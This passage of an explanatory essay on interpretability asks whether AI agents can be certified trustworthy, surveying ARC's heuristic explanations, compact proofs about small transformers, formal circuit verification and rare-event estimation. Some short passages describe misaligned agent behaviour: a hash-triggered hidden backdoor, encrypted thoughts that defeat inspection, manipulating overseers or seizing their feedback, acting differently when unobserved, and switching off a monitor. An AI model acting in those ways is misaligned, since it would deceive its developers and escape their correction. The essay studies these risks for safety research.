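ARC's comparison with optimisation also gives some reason to hope that a short account can exist. If developers shape an agent's conduct with 100,000 yes-or-no judgements, those judgements contain at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the size of the weights. But the judgements rely on ideas such as harm and permission, which the network learned from much more text, and an account that had to explain those ideas could be much longer.

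The measure works less well for rare disasters. If the observer expected the agent to misbehave only once in a billion chances, a perfect record over a million chances would carry about 0.0014 bits. The aim of lowering the total would then give almost no reason to look for the remaining fault. ARC hopes to use its explanations to estimate rare risks, but a low total would not show that an explanation was good enough to do so.

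### Systems with no shortcut

Another objection is that agents may be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out a million steps. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every day in between, but some systems seem to allow no such shortcut. Ecosystems are a standard example. Ecologists can often explain in hindsight why an invasive species spread, but they struggle to predict the next case. An agent in a rich environment also has many interacting parts, and its actions change the situations it will face. If agents are irreducible too, no one can work out from the weights what an agent will do any faster than by running it in that exact environment.

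The argument rests on an analogy with living systems rather than a theorem about trained agents. Even if the analogy holds, it only rules out predicting everything an agent does, and a certificate doesn't require that. For example, suppose a program outputs integers that nobody can predict without running it. If a final step doubles each output, a one-line proof shows that every result is even, although the results are still unpredictable.

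Biology has a few predictions of this kind. In most sexually reproducing species, about half the offspring are male. When one sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, so natural selection pushes the numbers back towards equality. The explanation is short and doesn't involve predicting any individual animal's life. People who doubt that networks can be understood in detail often accept such coarse predictions but expect them to be rare and narrow.

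It remains unclear whether trustworthiness is enough like evenness to have a short account. A final step that doubles an integer guarantees an even output, whatever the program does earlier. A final step that blocked certain commands would similarly prevent an agent from carrying out those commands, but only those. A guarantee against harm would have to cover how the agent chooses among its remaining actions.

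Irreducibility would also weaken the case for testing. If the only way to learn how an agent behaves in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, then a test run is poor evidence of how it will behave in a different one.

### Hidden structure elsewhere in the network

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team defends the attempt to understand networks completely. Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it is about to fail than people who know only that it works, who may get no warning. This matters because future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones.

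A commenter on the post asked what "full understanding" could mean and argued against three versions of it. One is that a person could answer any question about the network. The commenter considers this unattainable because the world is very detailed, networks inherit much of that detail, and nobody can hold it all in mind. Another is that the person could take each question separately and study only the relevant parts of the network. The commenter objects that a reliable answer also requires an argument that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which brings back all the detail the person hoped to leave out.

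The third version requires only reasonable arguments, not proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but came to doubt it because of two findings about language models. The first is self-repair, in which other components partly compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. The second is negative heads, which are attention components that suppress the answer other components promote.

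ARC describes the same problem in an image network, where one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. To guarantee what the later neuron does, someone would have to prove that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal. ARC considers this kind of proof unrealistic for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts, even those irrelevant to the behaviour, and each allowance weakens the guarantee. ARC would instead assume there is no anti-curve detector until someone points one out, and rely on a thorough search for hidden structure.

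Negative heads are awkward for this approach because they show that ordinary training can produce opposing parts, which the approach assumes are absent. They don't defeat it, since researchers found them and can include them in later explanations. But the assumption is only as reliable as the search for such parts.

The search could also fail if the structure is deliberately hard to find. Another commenter on Gao's post worries that an AI might encrypt its thoughts. Suppose an agent runs each input through a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random, and misbehaves only when the output equals one particular 256-bit number. ARC expects that no explanation of a circuit computing such a function will do better than treating its output as random. The estimated chance of misbehaviour would then be 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is right for typical inputs but useless against an attacker who chose the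 number by hashing their own message. ARC therefore expects to have to build its explanations alongside training, so that they can account for how the network was formed, including any backdoors.

The hidden-structure objection doesn't rule out short accounts. It doesn't apply to the 23-bit explanation, because the pattern covers every gate and so leaves no room for exceptions. It doesn't apply to the proof about even numbers either, because the last step doubles whatever number it receives, so the result is even regardless of the earlier steps. A short account of an agent would need either a pattern that covers the whole network or a limit on how the unexplained parts can affect the agent's actions. Such a pattern is hard to find in trained networks, because most of their components have weak connections to many others, and these weak connections jointly contribute to performance.

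### What the account would have to cover

Before giving an agent an important task, a developer might check its plan, its record or its reasoning to decide whether to trust it. Checking the plan works if people can follow it to the end. But if the agent proposes to set up a laboratory, run experiments and act on the results, its later steps depend on experiments not yet done. Nobody can review those steps in advance, so approving the plan amounts to trusting the agent's judgement.

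A good record justifies confidence when the next task resembles earlier ones and the agent has no reason to treat it differently. But the most dangerous tasks may have no safe equivalents to practise on, and a capable agent might well notice when it has real power for the first time.

Understanding the agent's reasoning could justify confidence that it will behave safely on a new task. The developer might not know what the agent will do, but would know which options it considers, how it ranks them and that it doesn't look for solutions that involve harming people. Even without proof, modest confidence would be valuable for some purposes.

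Developers who use a tool to understand an agent's reasoning usually trust the tool because it read earlier models correctly. If the new agent represents its reasoning differently, the tool may fail without warning. Developers would rely less on the tool's past record if they knew why it works.

A short account of an agent's reasoning would have to identify what determines its choices, show that this stays the same when the agent believes nobody is watching, and rule out other routes from input to action. Its length depends heavily on how training organised the network. If the agent ranks its options in one place by one standard, the account could be short. If its good conduct comes from thousands of separate habits, the account may have to cover each of them, and there would be less reason to expect the habits to extend to new situations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes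 memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

The standard by which the agent ranks its options may be hard to describe briefly. Consider an agent that adopts today whatever opinion it expects to hold after tomorrow's feedback from its overseers. For any claim x, the probability it assigns today equals the probability it expects, on average, to assign tomorrow: P_today(x) = E_today[P_tomorrow(x)]. If the agent can predict on Tuesday that its overseers will decide on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. This rule is short and appears to make the agent obedient, but the agent would also accept opinions that it had produced by manipulating its overseers, or by taking control of the feedback and approving of its own conduct.

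To close this gap, the agent has to distinguish legitimate feedback from the rest, which requires knowing what counts as manipulation and under what conditions people reason well. Courts already make some of these distinctions, for example when they decline to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. Nobody has a short list that covers every case, and legitimate reasoning may be as complicated as human values. Formal theories of ideal reasoning capture part of it but leave important choices open. A simple theory may still exist, but these difficulties are a reason to plan for a complex one.

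A complicated standard doesn't always require a long account. If the network has learned the concept of manipulation, the account can refer to that concept without spelling it out. Someone would then have to show that the network's concept matches the human one in unfamiliar cases and that it governs what the agent does. An agent with a roughly correct concept might also help people refine that concept, so the account would need to establish only that errors shrink. But if the concept missed even one effective way to manipulate people, that gap could corrupt the process of correction.

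A developer can also shorten the account by claiming less. The claim "This agent never tries to switch off its monitor" covers only one kind of action, so an explanation of why it is true can omit most of what makes an agent trustworthy. A set of such claims could support a decision about a particular use, provided the developer doesn't present them as a claim about trustworthiness in general.

### Which premises experiments could settle

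Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers can test how separate a network's knowledge is from its conduct by editing what it knows and measuring whether its conduct changes. They can check whether simple models of an agent predict its behaviour in new environments better than the irreducibility argument implies, and look for a single place where the network ranks its options. They can also remove or alter the parts that an explanation leaves out and measure how much the behaviour changes. Results from one network may not carry over to another, particularly if the two were trained differently.

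The evidence so far gives little reason to expect complete understanding. Gao reports that every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so the field tracks its progress with weaker ones. In *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC presents a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters and judges that the field is not close to fully understanding even these. ARC thinks this work is neglected partly because of confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. These findings are weaker evidence against an account of a single property, which could succeed even if much of the network remained unexplained.

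Experiments cannot test other premises in the same way. The no-coincidence conjecture is a mathematical claim, and deciding which conduct is acceptable involves a value judgement. The absence of hidden structure is partly testable, because a search can refute it but not prove it.

Developers may also be able to make short accounts more likely by training different kinds of models. Gao's team has trained small models with very few connections, in which simple behaviours depend on small groups of components. Gao doesn't expect this particular method to scale to the most capable models.

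## Proofs about small trained networks

Anyone can turn the 23-bit explanation of ARC's circuit into a proof, because ARC built the circuit to match the explanation exactly. A trained network matches its explanation only approximately, so a proof about the network has to allow for the difference. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much this allowance affects the proofs. ARC funded their search for compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than trying every input. They chose networks small enough that a computer could also try every input.

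### The Max-of-K experiment

The networks had to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiment K was 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network was a transformer with one layer, a single attention component, no block of ordinary neurons, and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of them, each from a different random seed (a number that determines the starting weights) and on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks gave the correct output for 99.92% of all inputs.

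Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem is that a certain program, run on any network with this layout, never outputs a number above the network's true accuracy. The calculation is a record of running that program on one network's weights. If the program outputs 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The theorem is short compared with the calculation, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measured its tightness by dividing the proved accuracy by the true accuracy. They devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of an even shorter proof.

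### From brute force to shorter proofs

The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers, so its bound equals the network's true accuracy. It uses no knowledge of how the network works. It takes about 140 trillion operations, and each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

To shorten the proof, the team first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Attention gives each number a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. In these networks the score rises steadily with the number, so a number gets about 3.4 times the share of one smaller by 1. The largest number therefore dominates the mix, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path, through which the last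 number affects the output without passing through attention, hardly matters either.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9. If the network is right when the first two numbers are both 5, and also when they are both 12, then it is right when they are 5 and 12, because averaging two effects can't give a result worse than the worse of the two. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are roughly 64³ ways to choose them, which gives the proof its name. The program also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying each one. The whole check takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

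Each network fails on about 13,000 inputs, but the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 unsettled. The program goes through the inputs in groups, so a developer who needed certainty could find out which groups it had settled and run the network only on those.

An even shorter proof uses the steep rise in attention to avoid checking every choice of three numbers. A number that exceeds all the others by 4 gets about 140 times the share of attention that the next largest gets, so the other numbers make little difference. For each pair of largest and last number, the program assumes the most harmful values for the rest and checks only once. It counts a sequence as a failure if another number comes too close to the largest, which rules out about 7% of sequences in the network the team studied most closely. The number of operations falls to about two million, and the proved accuracy falls to 70.2%.

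Half of that 70.2% depends on one trick. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of −10, because it adds the first part's lowest value, 0, to the second's, −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before bounding them removes most of this error.

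Other variants simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so one row can replace them all, provided the proof bounds the resulting error.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
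| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Attention scores bounded without multiplying out their matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last three strategies need less computation for attention, but the total hardly changes at this size because they still calculate in full how the network copies numbers to its output.

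The strategies also work on longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation that OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes. It proves 88.4% accuracy on average, compared with 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

One conclusion Gross and colleagues drew from these results is that shorter proofs both need and provide more understanding. To measure what a proof leaves unexplained, they counted the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the shorter proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since a proof that treats a component as a black box has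 to check all its cases, which makes the proof long and leaves the component unexplained.

Individual proofs give some independent support. The team couldn't shorten the part about copying, and they also lacked a detailed account of how the network copies. They also learned something about the network from the proofs. Replacing the direct path's effect with its average hardly changed the bound, so they concluded that this effect depends little on the last number. They acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

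The other conclusion is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. In a typical network, the main pattern in the table of attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next, but this ratio varied between networks. Where it was higher, proofs that relied on the main pattern gave tighter bounds at the same length. The trend was moderate, with the ratio accounting for about 41% of the variation in the bound in the type of proof where the trend was clearest. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds, because they compress the network more and lose more detail.

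In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to judge competing explanations of small networks. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and used it to build an idealised version of each network. This version is so symmetrical that running it on one input gives the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every input. They then bounded how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than any difference the bound allows, the real network must be right too.

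This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It proved nothing for roughly half. Many of these failures were informative, because inspection showed that the networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that it required. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

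The researchers who proposed that explanation had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a network for which the explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention of this kind, but a loose bound is only weak evidence against one, since whoever wrote the proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

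### How small errors compound

After researchers remove every pattern they understand from a network, the remainder looks like noise. Even if it is small, a proof must assume it does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs, because the worst-case assumptions compound from one step to the next.

For example, suppose each layer of a network has 100 units. Each unit multiplies the 100 numbers from the previous layer by either 0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern in the signs, and adds up the results. If every number entering the first layer is too high or too low by 0.01, each unit adds up 100 errors of size 0.001. If all the errors had the same sign, they would add up to 0.1. When their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √100 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is no larger than the original error. A proof that handles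 one layer at a time has to assume 0.1 and carry it into the next layer.

| Layers | Error bound, one layer at a time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 million | 0.01 |

The bound is looser than it needs to be because it ignores the fact that many of the paths from an input to an output cancel. Multiplying the weight matrices of the two layers together first accounts for this, and gives a limit of about 0.08 on the error in a typical unit after two layers. But this takes a million multiplications, whereas bounding the two layers in turn takes about 20,000. It also doesn't work if a nonlinear function such as ReLU comes between the layers, because no single matrix can then replace them.

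The Max-of-K networks show the same trade-off. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the network the team studied most closely, the part they couldn't explain changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. The best bound that avoided multiplying all four matrices together was 5.7. A calculation whose number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97, and a cruder one gave about 2,700. A number's score rises by about 7 when the number increases by 1, so an error of 1.85 is almost harmless, but an error of 97 could hide the difference between numbers 13 apart. Switching to the faster calculation cut one proof's accuracy bound from 63.5% to 29.3%.

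Large language models have many more layers, so bounds of this kind would quickly become useless unless someone found a reason for the errors to cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no such reason short enough for people to understand.

Proofs can lose this much even within a single layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew that such networks represent numbers as waves, but they could describe the block of ordinary neurons only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the block estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be

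∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k sets the frequency of the wave, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

To bound the error of the estimate, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. The height of a rectangle can therefore be wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where its neuron samples the curve. Adding up these errors over the neurons gives a bound for all inputs at once. In the main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the average area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but the team knows of no efficient way to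 calculate by how much. The proof also covers only what this block computes and does not establish how many sums the network gets right.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers can avoid some of this looseness by proving less. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network for inputs close to given images. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verification tool α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any input near those images. Their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the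 proof still succeeds.

They tested this on small image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. In the table, a component is a neuron in networks for handwritten digits and a filter in the others. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of an image.

| Images | Average circuit size, tested on samples | Share of these that match throughout the region | Average circuit size, with proof | Average time to find a circuit with proof |
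|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that passed the usual test failed somewhere in the region, but adding a few components was enough to get a guarantee. The usual method took less than half a second per circuit.

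Whether a circuit matches the network also depends on the constant values chosen for the omitted components. When Hadad and colleagues let those components take any values they could have in the region, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with constant values still matched the network. The program can also find circuits of similar size that pass this stricter test.

The smallest circuit can be hard to find because some unnecessary parts can only be removed together. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs, and a circuit has three parts, one that copies the second input and two that each copy the first. The output is "yes" if an odd number of parts give "yes". The two copies of the first input cancel, so the output always equals the second input. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which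 their program never stops at a circuit like this.

These guarantees limit what the omitted parts can do, which ordinary tests of a circuit don't. But the limit applies only near the chosen images, so such a proof could still miss a distant fault like the one in the three-neuron network. A circuit that matches the network also reproduces its mistakes, so the match doesn't show that the behaviour is safe.

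### What AI theorem provers change

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models is that the proofs are hard to write. Researchers have so far written them by hand, but AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could take over much of this work.

An AI prover could fill gaps in the existing proofs. Gross and colleagues only sketch proofs of some of their theorems, and they leave the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic to future work. A prover could also use a lot of computation to search for strategies without making the final proof longer. The sub-cubic proof already benefits from such a search. It uses a table showing how far the largest number must exceed the others before the network is reliably right. The simplest way to compute this table takes longer than brute force, but the proof only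 has to store the table and check it.

Making proofs easier to write doesn't by itself tighten their bounds. A machine-checked proof that a network is at least 70% accurate still allows it to be wrong 30% of the time. To get a better bound from a proof of the same length, the prover must find a better strategy, and one may not exist. Two results suggest that one often does. The averaging trick doubled the sub-cubic bound while barely lengthening the proof, and the structure that Wu and colleagues discovered raised the bound for some networks from 0% to nearly 100%. In both cases the original bound was loose because people had overlooked something about the network.

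The leftover noise may be different. In the example with 100 units per layer, the errors cancel because of 10,000 signs in each layer that follow no pattern. A proof that they cancel would have to consider the signs together, and even a more capable prover would have no pattern to use to shorten it. To find out which problem dominates, researchers could give an AI prover the Max-of-4 networks and a budget of two million operations. If the proved accuracy rose from 70% to nearly 99%, most of the looseness would have come from a lack of human ingenuity. If it barely moved despite a long search, that would suggest, but not prove, that these networks have no short and tight proofs.

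*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores making proofs easier to write by deriving them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the model's activations as combinations of a few features. The proof would still have to bound the crosscoder's errors, which could compound too. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, and researchers have since tried this on the same task.

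## Estimates that assume no hidden structure

Avoiding the worst-case assumptions that loosen the Max-of-K proofs would require proving that no hidden pattern makes the leftover errors add up. ARC gave up on proof as a long-term goal for large networks because it is so hard to prove that structure is absent. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with much simpler objects, such as the digits of π. The digits look random, but when ARC explained its decision in 2024, a proof that each digit appears equally often seemed out of reach.

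### The presumption of independence

ARC now looks for heuristic explanations, which rest on the same presumption of independence as the estimate for prime pairs. For π, this means treating each digit as a random draw from ten possibilities, so the best guess is that a tenth of the digits are zeros. The guess doesn't require a proof, but a newly discovered pattern could overturn it.

A small circuit that computes "(A and B) and (B and C)" shows how this happens. Each input is independently TRUE half the time, so each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time. If the brackets were unrelated, the whole circuit would be TRUE 1/16 of the time. But B appears in both brackets, so the circuit is TRUE whenever A, B and C all are, which happens 1/8 of the time. The estimate of 1/16 was reasonable for someone who had not noticed the repeated input, but it was only half the true value.

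Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied this approach to the Max-of-K model. Wu's estimator roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates come much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds do. However, unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be too high.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about a network's structure rather than from sampled runs, but it has no formal definition of the term. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer offers a working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

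Winer illustrates the rule with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and asks what share have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them at random and finds that 60 do, a sampling estimate would be 60%. A mechanistic estimator starts at 50%, because there is no known reason to favour either answer, and treats the numbers as unrelated. The 100 checks therefore count only for those 100 numbers, and the estimate rises by about a millionth of a percentage point. If the true share were 60%, the estimate would remain badly wrong until someone supplied an explanation for the excess.

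This rule is deliberate, because training selects a network for looking good on the inputs its developers try. ARC also applies it to individual neurons and to anything else a researcher derives from the network.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses random sampling as the benchmark for mechanistic estimators. Averaging N random samples gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single sample divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given suitable advice, can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

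The precise version concerns a network whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The aim is to estimate A(c), the average output over random values of x for a given c. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has a piece of advice whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. For any tolerance ε above zero, G uses the weights, the advice and c to produce a mechanistic estimate. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, and its error satisfies

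average over c of (G − A(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of the output.

The right-hand side is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.

The advice describes the network's structure, such as the repeated input in the small circuit. The context keeps the advice from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for the advice to list the answers, so it has to be useful for questions chosen at random.

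ARC gives an example with a circuit that takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation that assumes independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the advice can include that fact. Alternatively, only the first ten inputs may matter, and the circuit may by chance output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, because the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

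If it has time to run only 512 of them, it can assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this gain is modest, the general principle is only that such estimates can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for highly structured networks, which it thinks include trained ones.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

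ARC wants such estimators mainly for low-probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of events too rare to show up in samples. Suppose a developer has a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer could look for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely while training the model to make them less likely. Both steps require an estimate of the detector's average output, and sampling gives almost no information about that average when catastrophes are rare.

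Now suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. All three hold on 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸ of inputs, so someone who looked only at the detector's output would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect a single catastrophe. Someone who understood the structure could measure how often each condition holds and multiply the three frequencies. ARC estimates that this would take roughly three million samples in total, but the result would be crude because each condition would appear only about once. With 100 million samples per condition, each frequency would be accurate to about 10%, and the total number of samples would still be far below 10¹⁸.

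Multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions gives an accurate catastrophe rate only if the conditions are independent. If each occurs on one input in a million, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸. But suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that triggers all three. The catastrophe rate is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The phrase raises the frequency of each condition by only about 0.1%, which is too little to detect with a few million samples, so the developer would have to find the shared trigger by studying the network.

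### Wide random networks

For one class of networks, ARC researchers have found a more efficient way than sampling to estimate the average output of a particular network, given its weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

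Cumulant propagation does this without running the network on any input. It passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the average activations. Second-order cumulants are the variances of single activations and the covariances between pairs, which measure how much two activations rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how the distribution of the activations differs from a normal one.

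For example, a first layer might have two neurons whose totals are 0.6x + 0.8y and 0.8x − 0.6y, where the inputs x and y are independent and have variance 1. Each total has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. After ReLU, each activation has an average of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one activation from the other, its total has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If that total were normal, the neuron's average activation would be 0.40 × √0.68, or about 0.33.

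The correct figure is 0.28. The estimate is too high because the total is far from normally distributed. The total is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both earlier neurons are inactive. Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces this kind of error. The error is also smaller in wide networks, where each total sums hundreds of activations, because a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to normal.

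The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order, so the researchers choose a maximum order K. In their experiments on wide networks, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their algorithm reaches a sufficiently small target error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

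One part of the algorithm shows how easily an independence assumption can go wrong. To carry cumulants through ReLU, the algorithm approximates a long series by its first few terms. This works for two different neurons because their covariance is small in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network widens, so the omitted terms matter. The algorithm includes corrections for such cases, and when Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling with width.

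In networks 256 neurons wide, and with the same amount of computation, the better versions of the algorithm had about 1,000 times less mean squared error than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

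The results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's total exceeded 3 and estimated how often it did. With the same amount of computation as their algorithm, sampling could run 5,695 inputs, and it does worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly one in 57 million.

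The estimates can also guide training, because a program can calculate how they change with each weight. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16, without showing it any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope this kind of training could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training examples.

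### Other random problems and a public contest

ARC has also applied the approach to averages of long products, such as the share of possible true-or-false assignments that solve a random 3-SAT puzzle. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so for 20 unrelated clauses the share would be (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. Clauses that share variables are related, so this estimate is inexact for them. The estimator in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer. ARC reports that such methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on random 3-SAT and on a geometric problem about overlapping half-spaces. They fall further behind sampling on the permanent, a sum of products over the entries of a matrix.

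In 2026 ARC ran a public contest on AIcrowd about the problem of random networks. Entrants could use any method to write programs that estimated the average activations in a network's last layer with a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used the same set of inputs for every network and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

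The organisers then changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries closed in October. The change makes sense for developing new methods, but the first phase is still evidence that depth is a serious problem for these estimates, even in untrained networks.

### Small trained networks that remain unexplained

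Trained networks are harder still. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The largest network ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
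|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Nearly full explanation, roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no estimate that matches sampling |

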